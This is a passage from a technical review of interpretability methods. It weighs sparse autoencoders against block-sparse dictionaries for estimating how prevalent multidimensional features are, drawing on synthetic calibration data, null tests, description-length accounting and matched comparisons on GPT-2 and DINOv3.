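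Huang and Hahn suggest treating each group of mutually exclusive values as one irreducible feature, because the values depend on each other and are independent of other groups. Under the definition of Engels and colleagues, however, such a group is a mixture and therefore reducible. A weekday circle and a list of dog breeds would be equally good candidates for a subspace under Huang and Hahn's method, but the prevalence figure depends on the distinction between them.

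### Whether a one-dimensional answer is possible

If a layer has thousands of features, each a single direction, and about ten are active at a time, the correct prevalence of irreducible features is zero.

Neighbour-distance minimization, as Huang and Hahn ran it, would divide this layer into pieces of at least 32 dimensions, the smallest it can produce. Even if it started from one-dimensional pieces, most features would still have to share pieces or spread across several, because the layer has thousands of features in 768 dimensions.

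A mixture of factor analyzers would also give a multidimensional answer. In a region where one particular feature is always present, the other features still vary between activations, and the ten columns of Wᵢ would represent the strongest of them. The "National" region may be an example. One of its directions promotes words such as "Historic" and "Register", another promotes words about football and hockey, and a third promotes words about committees and Congress. These could easily be separate one-dimensional features. A tester could train mixtures with fewer columns and see how much worse they fit, but this would measure how many other features vary within a region, not how many dimensions each feature has.

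SMixAE and block-sparse dictionaries can in principle give the correct answer, because they represent an activation as a sum and a unit can leave some of its dimensions unused. In practice they are biased against it. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that wide blocks tend to merge straight features, and wide blocks also tend to use spare dimensions, even under Dalili and Mahdavi's rank penalty. The comparison therefore has to include units of width one, trained in the same way as the wider ones.

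The partition could still serve as a check on individual blocks. If a block draws strongly on two subspaces that neighbour-distance minimization found to be nearly independent, it has probably merged separate features. A block that lies within one subspace passes this check but may still be reducible, because the method does not test for independent parts within a subspace.

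## Calibrating on synthetic data with known dimensions

Block-sparse dictionaries tend to make single directions look multidimensional. Nobody can measure this bias on a real network, because the true dimensions of its features are unknown. Artificial activations avoid this problem because the tester chooses the features, their dimensions and how often each one occurs. The tester then adds the features together, trains a dictionary on the sums and compares it with the chosen features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same approach to check whether common SAE scores rise and fall with how well the SAEs recover known features.

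### Building the data

Fel and colleagues built their artificial activations as follows:

1. Choose 128 features. Half are line segments, and half are curved or flat shapes of seven types: circles, discs, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices.
2. Centre each shape and rescale it to the same average size. Otherwise a Swiss roll, whose raw coordinates reach about 14, would dominate the training loss.
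3. Place each shape in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space.
4. For each activation, pick four features at random, pick a random point on each, and add the four vectors.

The features need about 237 dimensions in total, so they overlap in the 128 available, as features in superposition do. Fel and colleagues added no noise.

A feature's dimension doesn't determine whether it is reducible, so to calibrate a prevalence estimate, a tester also has to label each feature as reducible or irreducible. A Swiss roll, which is a sheet rolled into a spiral, is reducible under the definition of Engels and colleagues because the position along the roll's axis is independent of the position on the spiral. It separates into a two-dimensional spiral and a one-dimensional line. Half of the 128 features are multidimensional, and about nine of these are Swiss rolls. Splitting each roll into its two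 parts gives about 137 features, of which 64, or 47%, are irreducible and multidimensional.

### Whether blocks find the features

For each feature, Fel and colleagues found the block whose activity best predicts the feature's presence. They scored the dictionary by the share of variance in the feature's contribution that this block reconstructs by itself. A calculation given the true subspaces and the true list of active features scored 0.99, which is the practical maximum.

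Fel and colleagues' three block-sparse featurizers scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many of its best-fitting atoms as the feature has dimensions. SMixAE scored 0.71, and 0.85 with the changes that make it resemble a vanilla block-sparse featurizer. The mixture of factor analyzers scored 0.38, and 0.88 with its subspaces added instead of averaged.

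These scores are probably close to the best case, because Fel and colleagues reported each method at its best settings. The vanilla version did best with four active blocks, the true number of active features, which would be unknown for a real network. Jerpelea and Ananthram used the same kind of data and also allowed four active blocks, but their Grassmannian dictionary averaged only 0.77. Over ten training runs, every feature ended up in a single block at least once. Segments, spheres, helices and tori were recovered well in almost every run, while the other shapes often were not. Tournament Top-K, the selection rule that skips overlapping blocks, raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

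Jerpelea and Ananthram also tested whether an SAE can match the block-sparse dictionary if its latents are grouped after training. Their SAE scored 0.36 without grouping, and 0.60 or 0.65 with two ways of grouping latents by when they fire. When they made some features tend to occur together, the grouped scores fell to 0.41 and 0.59, while the block-sparse dictionary stayed at 0.77. Bhalla and colleagues explain that grouping is fragile because latents that fire together may represent the same curved feature, or only two concepts that often appear in the same text.

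A high recovery score doesn't show that a block has the right dimension, however. Suppose a block of width three holds three unrelated segments at right angles. When one of them is present, each of the other two is present with probability 3/127, or 2.4%. The block's output is wrong only when another segment is also present, and this error accounts for about 4.7% of the variance, so all three segments would score about 0.95. A dictionary that merged all 64 segments like this could match the published scores and still contain about 21 blocks that look three-dimensional but hold no multidimensional feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram's merged blocks show that this can happen in practice.

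### How many units a feature takes

Dalili and Mahdavi varied the dimension directly. They placed 256 features, with between one and 16 dimensions each, in a 768-dimensional space, and summed four at a time with a little noise. Every dictionary had 4,096 atoms. For a TopK SAE, they counted the atoms that supply 90% of the reconstruction within a feature's subspace. For SASA, they counted the blocks needed to span 90% of that subspace. The averages over three training runs were:

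| True dimension | SAE atoms, 64 active | SAE atoms, 32 active | Blocks of width 16, 4 active | Blocks of width 8, 4 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

With 64 active latents, the SAE used about two atoms per dimension throughout, presumably one for each end of each axis. Halving the number of atoms therefore gives roughly the right dimension on this data.

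With 32 active latents, the same pattern holds up to 12 dimensions, but at 16 the count jumps to 646.8. A 16-dimensional feature would need half of the active latents, leaving the other half for three other features. The jump fits the covering bound, but the SAE also explained much less of these features' variance (47.1%, down from 92.6%), so the 647 atoms are better described as many small contributions to a poor reconstruction than as an accurate tiling.

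The SASA counts are close to the minimum possible, which is good evidence that blocks can keep a multidimensional feature together. A block of width 16 counts as one unit whether its feature has one dimension or 12, so the counts don't estimate dimension. The settings were also favourable, because 4,096 atoms in blocks of 16 make 256 blocks, one for each feature, and the number of active blocks matched the number of active features.

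Even with these settings, blocks of width 16 explained less of the variance in one-dimensional features (97.8%) than the SAE with 64 active latents (99.5%). The blocks did better at every larger dimension in the table. With 32 active values, though, the SAE also did better at 12 dimensions, explaining 94.3% of the variance compared with 84.1% for the blocks, presumably because a 12-dimensional feature needs two of the four active blocks of width eight. Comparing them at only one block width could therefore favour the SAE on multidimensional features.

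### Why rank readings run high

Another way to estimate a feature's dimension is to count the directions that its block uses. In Dalili and Mahdavi's rank test, eight of 128 features were active at a time, and SASA had 128 blocks of width ten. The features had one to eight dimensions. The effective ranks, counted up to 90% of the squared strength of each block's learned map, were:

| | One-dimensional features | Eight-dimensional features | Variance explained |
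|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rank penalty | 7.1 | 8.1 | 98.3% |
| With the rank penalty | 4.2 | 7.9 | 97.2% |

Without the penalty, effective rank is almost useless as a measure of dimension, because it rises by only one when the true dimension rises by seven. A block of width ten that used all its directions equally would have an effective rank of nine, so the 7.1 measured for a one-dimensional feature is close to the maximum. The penalty separates the two kinds of feature much better and reduces accuracy only slightly, but the effective rank of one-dimensional features is still far too high.

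The bias is more likely to come from spare capacity than from bad matches between blocks and features. If all eight sizes are equally common, the features need 576 dimensions in total, while the dictionary has 1,280 atoms. Without a penalty, training does not discourage using the extra atoms, which can reduce the error slightly by picking up parts of other features. Bad matches are an unlikely cause because Dalili and Mahdavi averaged only over blocks that captured at least half of their feature's subspace.

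This problem did not appear in a simpler test, in which Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on a circle, a sphere and a helix with only one block of width four active at a time. The effective ranks were correct, at two, three and three. The two tests differ in several settings, so superposition may not be the only reason for the different results, but data with one feature at a time is too easy for calibration.

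*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It reports accurate estimates of dimension on artificial data with a different kind of autoencoder, and proves that this autoencoder's best solutions recover certain data spread over a union of curved shapes. Each point in a union lies on one shape, so if activations are sums of several features, the method would need a separate test on sums.

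The bias may also be a different size in a language model, so there is no reason to assume that a single direction in GPT-2 would have a rank of 4.2. The penalty's coefficient was 300 in the artificial test and 0.5 in the GPT-2 dictionary, though these numbers are not directly comparable because the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the activations. Fel and colleagues did not use their artificial data to check whether stable rank has a similar bias.

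Fel and colleagues did check one trained block for a related error, a block of width 16 in the image model InceptionV1 that represents the orientation of curves. Its output contains a circle plus patterns that repeat two and three times per full turn, which carry 18.3% and 12.0% of the variance. They kept the circle in the block's input, replaced everything else with noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The extra patterns then carried 0.04% each. This rules out noise as their source but doesn't rule out merging, because a block that held several features that vary with orientation would produce the same result.

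### Correcting a biased share

If calibration gives the error rates, a tester can correct the measured share. Let p be the true share of multidimensional features, s the share of them that the procedure catches, and f the share of one-dimensional features that it misreads as multidimensional. Then

observed share = s·p + f·(1 − p)

p = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the procedure labels 30% of one-dimensional features as multidimensional and correctly identifies 95% of multidimensional ones. If it labels 60% of all features as multidimensional, the corrected share is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 46%. Out of 1,000 features, about 462 would be multidimensional, and the procedure would identify 439 of them. It would also mislabel 161 of the 538 one-dimensional features, for a total of 600 labeled multidimensional. No published experiment has measured either error rate for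 a complete procedure of this kind.

The correction is much less reliable if multidimensional features are rare. With the same error rates, a true share of 5% would produce an observed share of about 33%. If the tester had estimated f at 25% instead of 30%, the corrected share would be 12%, and at 35% it would be negative. In the first example, the same mistakes would move the corrected share only to 50% or 42%. To detect a true share of 5%, the tester needs a procedure that misclassifies perhaps 1% of one-dimensional features, and needs to know that rate quite precisely.

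The error rates also depend on the cut-off. If a tester classified every block with an effective rank above two as multidimensional, they would probably misclassify nearly all one-dimensional features when using the unpenalized SASA dictionary. Then f would be almost as large as s, so the denominator would be close to zero and no correction could recover the true share.

The formula assumes one unit per feature, so it ignores splitting and merging. A better approach is to make several artificial data sets in which, for example, 0%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of features are irreducible, and run the whole procedure, including the final check for irreducibility, on each. The tester can then plot the reported share against the true share and use the curve to correct the share reported for a real network.

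### The missing null test

The most important point on that curve is zero, where every feature is a single direction. The procedure should report no irreducible features there, so any fraction it does report is its false-positive rate. The synthetic features also have to occur together as real ones do. In Fel and colleagues' data, when one feature is present, another given feature is present only 2.4% of the time. In text, "Food" is present every time "Potatoes" is, which makes merging the two much more advantageous.

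No one appears to have published this test for block-sparse dictionaries. Jerpelea and Ananthram's correlated data come closest, but half of their features were curved, and the result they report is recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, supply suitable data but trained only SAEs with single-direction latents on it. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and it generates each activation as follows:

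1. Draw a random number for each feature, with correlations between the numbers.
2. Switch a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold, which sets how often the feature fires. The rates range from 40% down to 0.05%.
3. Give each active feature a random strength.
4. Apply a hierarchy. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent is active.
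5. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength, and add the results.

Each activation contains 34 active features on average. Even SAEs, which assume each feature is a single direction, did not fully recover these features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored how well each latent's firing matched its feature's, with 1 being a perfect match. The best SAE reached 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but slightly lowered this score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the drop to latents that mix correlated features.

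Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a matching-pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, reconstructed activations best but matched the true features poorly. When they squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while the features it learned got worse. They suggest that a more flexible encoder can exploit the overlap between features without learning the features themselves. Blocks are also more flexible than single latents, so they might similarly improve reconstruction on data that contain no multidimensional features.

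To run the null test, a tester would train dictionaries of several block widths on these data, with width one as the control, and apply the full procedure. The tester would then repeat it with the same firing rates but with the correlations and family trees switched off. The difference between the two false-positive rates would show how much of the error comes from features that occur together. The tester would also need to choose the number of blocks carefully, because too few blocks could cause merging on their own. The benchmark's recommended size is 4,096 latents, and splitting that many atoms into blocks of four gives only 1,024 blocks for 16,384 features, so some merging of this kind is likely.

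The family trees would also test the irreducibility check. The benchmark multiplies a child's strength by its parent's, so strong parents tend to have strong children. If a block holds both, its two coordinates depend on each other whenever both features are present, and a check that looked only for dependence on those inputs would call the block irreducible, even though the pair is a mixture, like "Food" and "Potatoes". The data should exclude pairs that *always* occur together. As Peng and colleagues point out, such features can't be disentangled, so a block that merged them would not be a fair example of a false positive.

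Making the features occur together realistically is harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, strength of correlation or depth of hierarchy for a language model. A tester could instead record which latents of a real SAE fire on each token and how strongly, give every latent a new random direction, and add up the results. The features would then co-occur realistically, but the data might not be a true null. If several latents tile a curve of years, their activity rises and falls in overlapping ranges, so the sum traces a curve even when their directions are random. Shuffling each latent's strengths among the tokens where it fires would remove only some of this structure.

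A tester could therefore run both versions and report the range. If the false-positive rate were 2% on the benchmark and 10% on the data derived from an SAE, an observed share of 12% would correspond to a true share of about 2% to 11%, assuming the procedure catches 95% of multidimensional features.

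## Comparing the two kinds of dictionary at equal cost

After calibrating on artificial data, the tester can train an SAE and a block-sparse dictionary on a real network and compare them. Comparing how well they reconstruct activations with the same number of non-zero values per activation tests very little, because the SAE should reconstruct better whatever the network's features are like.

### Why equal scalar sparsity favours the SAE

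Suppose a dictionary has G blocks of b atoms each, and k blocks are active. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of kb atoms. A scalar code with the same atoms and kb active values can use the same weights, so it can match every reconstruction the block code produces. It can also use combinations that the block code can't, such as two atoms from one block and one from another. The best scalar code therefore never reconstructs worse than the best block code.

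For an ordinary SAE, the argument holds only if the dictionary contains each atom twice, once with each sign. Copying 4,096 blocks of six therefore takes 49,152 latents instead of 24,576. The number of active values stays the same because only one latent in each opposite pair is active at a time. If a tester gives both dictionaries 24,576 atoms, the guarantee no longer applies.

Also, the argument concerns the best possible codes, which a trained encoder may not find. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared several SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with the same dictionary width and about 32 active values. A TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance, and a matching-pursuit SAE explained 96%. Both use single directions, so the difference comes from how they choose and train those directions. Although it reconstructed better, the matching-pursuit SAE had 874 duplicated atoms in its dictionary,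 compared with 15 for TopK.

Blocks could beat a TopK SAE for a similar reason, since choosing 20 blocks from 4,096 may be easier for a simple encoder than choosing 120 latents from 24,576. A win for blocks at equal scalar sparsity is therefore weak evidence about features. A narrow loss is more informative, because it means the atoms in each block are mostly useful together. In GPT-2, for example, SASA reconstructed slightly worse than SAEs with the same number of active values. But atoms can also be useful together because separate features often occur together.

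The advantage reverses when the two dictionaries have equal numbers of active *units*. A six-dimensional block can do anything a signed latent can by leaving five of its dimensions unused, so the best blocks never do worse than the best signed latents.

### What a tester can hold equal

Other budgets favour one side too, though less predictably. The table uses blocks of six as its example.

| Held equal | Example | Which side it favours |
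|---|---|---|
| Active values | 120 latents, 20 blocks | The SAE, which can combine any 120 atoms |
| Active units | 20 latents, 20 blocks | Blocks, which supply six numbers each |
| Atoms | 24,576 latents, 4,096 blocks | The SAE, if the layer has many one-dimensional features |
| Total units | 4,096 latents, 4,096 blocks | Blocks, which have six times as many atoms |
| Parameters | Same number of trained weights | Whichever dictionary has no separate encoder |
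| Training tokens | 300 million for each | Possibly blocks, if the SAE tiles |
| Bits | Same total message length | Depends on how the code assigns bits |

For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi gave both kinds of dictionary the same number of atoms, active values and training tokens, and the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. For DINOv3, Fel and colleagues kept the number of blocks and active blocks fixed along each curve and varied the block width. A dictionary with blocks of width three therefore had three times as many atoms and active values as the single-direction baseline. Because of this difference, the two methods of comparison could rank the same dictionaries in opposite orders on reconstruction.

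Matching the dictionaries by number of parameters is almost the same as matching them by number of atoms, except that the Grassmannian dictionary has no separate encoder. It can therefore have about twice as many atoms as a dictionary with a separately trained encoder and the same number of parameters.

Matching tokens also roughly matches the cost of the experiment. On Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing the activations takes about 25 times as long as training SASA on them. They argue that equal tokens put a tiling SAE at a disadvantage, because each atom needs its own examples. If one atom is active at a time and N atoms share a feature, the number of examples needed for every atom to get at least one, with probability 1 − δ, is at least

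(N − 1) ln(N(1 − δ)/δ)

For a circle covered by 16 signed atoms, this gives about 86 examples at 95% probability. Their guarantee for estimating the circle's plane directly to 10% error, in a layer with 768 dimensions, requires about 530,000. That is surely far more than necessary, but the two bounds don't show that blocks need fewer examples for a circle. The argument that they do is stronger for features with many dimensions, where the number of atoms needed for tiling grows very quickly.

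### Counting bits

Bits offer a way to put the two dictionaries on one scale. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the dictionary, and the sender wants to transmit an activation to a set accuracy. The sender has to specify which units are active and what their values are. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed judging SAEs by the length of this message, and gave a rough upper bound:

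L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here D is the number of latents and B is the number of bits for each value. A published SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on average. With 7 bits per value, the message takes about 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 entries at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. This comparison favors the SAE because it loses about 7% of the variance.

The measure also penalizes the trick that Gao and colleagues warned about, an enormous SAE with a separate latent for every possible activation. Its L0 is 1, but the sender needs many bits to say which latent is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. They seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs.

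They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs of different sizes that all reached the same error. The shortest descriptions came from SAEs of intermediate width and sparsity, whose features looked like pen strokes. These descriptions were also the most sensible, at least in this case. The features of wider, sparser SAEs resembled whole digits, while those of narrower, denser SAEs were small fragments.

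Blocks can save many bits on the list of active units. Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009), in *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, made this point for statistical models whose variables come in groups. If a whole group is either in or out, the sender needs to name only the group. If all choices are equally likely, naming 120 of 24,576 latents takes

log₂ C(24,576, 120) ≈ 1,089 bits

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Naming 20 of 4,096 blocks takes

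log₂ C(4,096, 20) ≈ 179 bits

Dalili and Mahdavi used these budgets for GPT-2. The blocks need 910 fewer bits for labels. If each latent's value takes 7 bits and each block coordinate takes 8 (the extra bit is for its sign), the totals are 1,929 bits for the SAE and 1,139 for the blocks.

The blocks could then reconstruct considerably worse and still have the shorter message. Halving the standard deviation of the error in one direction takes about one more bit. If the leftover error is spread evenly over GPT-2's 768 dimensions, 790 bits are enough to correct for about four times as much error variance. Comparing reconstruction error alone could therefore favour the SAE even when the blocks need fewer bits in total.

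Fel and colleagues count all of these costs in one formula:

total = labels + values + residual + dictionary

The *labels* take log₂ C(G, k) bits, as above. The number of bits for the *values* depends on how much a block's coordinates vary when the block is active. A direction with variance σ² takes about ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, where δ is the error allowed in each direction, and none if σ² is below δ. The bits for the *residual*, the part of the activation that the dictionary misses, are counted in the same way.

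Encoding the dictionary itself takes ½Gb(d − b) log₂ N bits, where G is the number of blocks, b is their width, and d is the dimension of the layer. These bits are divided among the N activations the dictionary is used for. For 8,192 blocks of width three in a layer with 768 dimensions, that is 2.5 bits per activation if N is 100 million, but 187 if N is one million. A tester should state N, since a small value penalizes large dictionaries heavily.

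### The DINOv3 comparison

To use this formula, Fel and colleagues had to decide how much error to allow. They rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured how well simple linear models could still use them for three tasks. Performance on image classification and segmentation (labelling each part of an image) hardly dropped until R², the share of variance preserved, fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. They therefore allowed errors of 20% and 10% of the variance, and also tried 5% and 1%.

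This is a sensible way to avoid counting detail that nothing uses, but rounding adds a little noise everywhere, whereas a dictionary can lose a rare feature completely and still reconstruct the rest well, so two reconstructions with an R² of 0.8 may not be equally useful.

Fel and colleagues then trained 96 dictionaries of each of their three types, varying the number of blocks, the number of active blocks and the width. At the 20% error level, Grassmannian blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions for every number of blocks and active blocks tested. The best width was between two and four, and it fell slightly as the number of blocks grew.

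The vanilla version gave a weaker result. Its best width was one, two or three, depending on the setting, so in some settings single directions did as well as any block. The vanilla version at width one is also closer to a standard SAE. The Grassmannian encoder can't correct for overlap between separate latents, while the atoms within a block are perpendicular and need no correction. The Grassmannian baseline may therefore be unusually weak, which would exaggerate the benefit of blocks. Fel and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the vanilla dictionary already being free to spread structure over several atoms. Group-lasso blocks saved the most on labels and worked at larger widths, but left a larger residual.

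The grid allowed single-direction dictionaries at most 64 active values and block dictionaries up to 384. This could favour blocks, but the lower limit probably doesn't matter much under this way of counting bits. In a dictionary with 32,768 latents, going from 64 active latents to 192 adds about 1,031 bits for labels alone. To offset those bits, the extra latents would have to cut the residual variance to less than a sixth of its previous value in all 768 dimensions. If labels took fewer bits, though, an SAE could use more active latents within the same total, and the limit might matter a great deal.

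Description length varies only slightly around the best block width, and Fel and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than any particular number. The best width also shrinks as dictionaries grow, which is another reason for caution. They tested up to 32,768 blocks, and if the trend continues, the best width could approach one in much larger dictionaries.

### From shorter descriptions to prevalence

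Even a reliable best width of three wouldn't mean that most features are three-dimensional, or that any are. Suppose 60% of active features have one dimension and 40% have five, each label costs 13 bits, and each coordinate costs 7 bits whether the feature needs it or not. A five-dimensional feature takes two blocks of width three, or five of width one. The average cost per active feature is:

| Block width | One-dimensional feature | Five-dimensional feature | Average |
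|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 bits | 100 bits | 52.0 bits |
| 2 | 27 bits | 81 bits | 48.6 bits |
| 3 | 34 bits | 68 bits | 47.6 bits |
| 5 | 48 bits | 48 bits | 48.0 bits |

The best width is three, although no feature has three dimensions. Like reconstruction error, the average is weighted towards common features, so it is closer to a count by token than by feature.

Co-occurrence is a more serious problem, because it lets blocks save bits even on single directions. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10 of every 1,000 tokens, and together on 8 of them. Coding their labels separately takes about 162 bits per 1,000 tokens. If one block holds both features, its label takes only 94 bits, but the sender must also send a zero whenever one of the features is missing. At 7 bits per value, the zeros add 28 bits, for a total of 122. The block therefore saves bits even though it contains two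 one-dimensional features. With these numbers, merging saves bits whenever the features coincide on more than about six of their ten appearances.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) gives a related result for ordinary SAEs, using a simplified model in which every feature is a single direction that is either on or off. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, its best dictionary may merge some of them. In an example with three features and two latents that may both be active, replacing the atom for feature B with one for A and B together is better if A accompanies B more than half the time. The model assumes that features are at right angles and equally strong, so the exact threshold won't carry over to a real network. But it shows that even perfect training can produce merged features. Merging is even more advantageous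 in a block, which can keep a separate strength for each feature.

Real SAEs contain families of latents that occur together without forming a multidimensional feature. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found such families in embeddings of scientific papers. It applied the projection method of Engels and colleagues to these families and found no curves or irreducible structures. The points for documents with only one active latent from a family lay along straight lines, as expected from a mixture. These families could shorten a block-sparse description without adding to the prevalence of irreducible features.

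### A baseline that can use co-occurrence

The label formula treats every set of active units as equally likely. A better code would give common units shorter labels, which would reduce the blocks' advantage. If a tenth of the units account for 90% of the activity in both GPT-2 dictionaries, the SAE's labels fall from about 1,089 bits to 787 and the blocks' labels from 179 to 131. The gap shrinks from 910 bits to about 656, although the ratio hardly changes.

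The larger correction lets the code use the fact that some latents predict others. In the example of A and B, a code for the joint pattern (both, only A, only B or neither) takes about 109 bits per 1,000 tokens. The block took 122 and the separate labels 162, so the block no longer gives the shortest description. A tester needs this baseline to rule out co-occurrence as the explanation for a shorter description.

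Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in trees, so that the sender mentions "bird" only after "animal". They describe groups of latents that are active together as an example of such a structure. Huang and colleagues allow more general graphs, in which a variable takes few bits to send if it is linked to one the sender has already named. A tester could apply either idea to an existing SAE without retraining it.

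Bhalla and colleagues used an Ising model to find groups of latents. They did not count bits with it, but it could be used that way because it assigns a probability to every pattern of activity, and a pattern with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. An SAE with 24,576 latents has about 302 million pairs, so storing a link for every pair would add roughly 40 bits per activation if spread over 100 million activations, which is small compared with a gap of several hundred bits. Calculating exact probabilities is impractical for so many latents, but the sender could transmit the state of each latent in turn and predict it from those already sent.

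Training the dictionary for such a code would be fairer still. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) describes a suitable design for images. The design keeps one direction per latent but adds the term ½zᵀMz to the sparsity penalty, where M is a learned matrix of interactions between latents. Latents that often occur together can then incur a smaller penalty for activating together.

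Handling dependence better can also improve single directions in other ways. An ordinary SAE encodes each patch of an image separately, although neighbouring patches usually show the same object. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) added a training term that encourages part of the code to agree between neighbours. Their SAE recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 artificial settings, and its features in DINOv2, an earlier relative of DINOv3, were easier to interpret, but it reconstructed fine detail less well. Fel and colleagues had found that, with 64 units active, maps of where units are active were about five times smoother for blocks of width four than for single directions. Some of that advantage may therefore come from the baseline's weak code rather than its one-dimensional units.

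If blocks still gave shorter descriptions than a baseline of this kind, co-occurrence would be a much less likely explanation. But equal description lengths would not be evidence against multidimensional features. Suppose two signed latents span the plane of a circle and are always active together. A joint code uses one label for the pair, as a block does, so the two descriptions are equally long. The same is true for two independent properties that always occur together, such as the idealised latitude and longitude, even though these are reducible.

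The dependence between its coordinates distinguishes the circle, but the formula of Fel and colleagues ignores that dependence. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with an allowed error variance of 0.01 in each direction, the formula assigns 2.8 bits to each coordinate, or 5.6 in total. A sender who knew that the points lay on a circle could transmit only the angle, in about 3.7 bits. If the coordinates were independent, coding them together would not reduce the total.

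The remaining step is to count the bits that blocks save in the null test on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark, where every feature is a single direction. If blocks shortened the description by 10% there and by 12% on a real network, most of the real saving could come from single-direction features that occur together. If blocks saved nothing on the benchmark, the 12% would be much stronger evidence for multidimensional features, provided that features occur together about as often in the benchmark as in the network.

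## What matched comparisons in language models found

The most closely matched comparison on a language model is Dalili and Mahdavi's test of SASA on GPT-2 small. They trained every dictionary on layer 7 activations from 300 million tokens of web text, with 24,576 atoms and about 120 active values per token. SASA groups its atoms into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active per token. The baselines are TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK picks the largest latents across a batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the first latents have to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Most of the scores are averages over three random seeds.

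The comparison is closely but not fully matched. SASA's learning rate warmed up over the first 1,000 steps and its inputs were rescaled to a standard size, while the baselines had neither adjustment. It's unclear which side these differences favour.

### Preserved predictions

To test reconstruction, Dalili and Mahdavi replaced GPT-2's activations with each dictionary's reconstruction of them and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. On their scale, the original activations score 100% and zeros score 0%. SASA scored 98.7% and the SAEs scored between 99.6% and 99.7%, so SASA fell short of 100% by three to four times as much.

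Some loss is expected at equal scalar sparsity, whatever the features are like, so only its size is informative. In dictionaries with 12,288 atoms and 120 active values, the TopK SAE scored 99.5%, and blocks of width two, four, six and eight scored 99.0%, 98.8%, 98.5% and 98.4%. Nearly half of the total loss comes from the step from single latents to pairs. If most features had two or more dimensions, pairing atoms should cause almost no loss. But this step also includes the differences in training, so not all of its loss comes from the pairing.

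Blocks compare less well when prediction quality is held equal instead of the number of active values. In the same dictionaries, a TopK SAE with only 30 active latents scored 98.7%, slightly better than 20 blocks of width six with their 120 values. At 7 bits per latent value and 8 per block coordinate, as in the earlier calculation, the SAE's message takes about 510 bits and the blocks' about 1,119, whereas the blocks had the shorter message when the numbers of active values were equal. The two messages would be the same length if only about 44 of the 120 block coordinates, or roughly two per block, needed any bits. Many blocks may well meet this condition, since a coordinate that hardly varies takes few bits to encode. Even so, these figures give no clear evidence that the typical feature in GPT-2 needs more than one or two dimensions.

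### Absorption of first letters

The second measure is absorption, in which a feature's main latent does not activate and a more specific latent represents the feature instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because the latent for snakes already includes the direction for S. Anyone using the S latent to find words beginning with S would miss "snake".

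The standard benchmark uses prompts that ask for a word's first letter and records the activation at the word. For each letter, a classifier picks up to ten latents that best predict it, called the letter's main latents. A separate linear probe finds the direction in which the whole activation encodes the letter. *Full* absorption means every main latent is inactive while one other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along that direction. *Mean* absorption includes partial cases, where the main latents supply some of the component and other latents supply the rest.

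SASA's full absorption was 8.7%, compared with 21.4% for BatchTopK, the best SAE, and 22.8% for TopK. Matryoshka had 35.0%, which is surprising because its nested design was partly meant to reduce absorption. Either the design works poorly in this setting or Dalili and Mahdavi's version could have been tuned better.

This result provides little evidence about multidimensional features, because "begins with S" is a very strong candidate for a single direction. If blocks help here, they help with one-dimensional features that overlap in meaning. They could do this simply by merging features. A block that holds both "begins with S" and "snake" is active for either, so the S feature is no longer missed. Such merging is one of the main errors that a prevalence estimate has to avoid.

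The scoring also favors blocks, because Dalili and Mahdavi scored SASA's coordinates one at a time, as if each were a latent. When a block is active, all six of its coordinates are almost always non-zero, so a main coordinate can count as active only because something else activated its block. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* leaves the absorption score out of its audit of general quality scores, on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure.

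### Absorption in concept families

Dalili and Mahdavi then extended the test to ten families of concepts, each with 4 to 16 members: weekdays, months, seasons, directions, colours, numbers, countries, US cities, languages and animals. A probe finds the direction for the whole family, such as "this is a weekday", and absorption occurs when the family's main units don't account for that direction. This time they scored each block as one unit, using everything it adds to the reconstruction, so the choice of axes inside the block doesn't matter.

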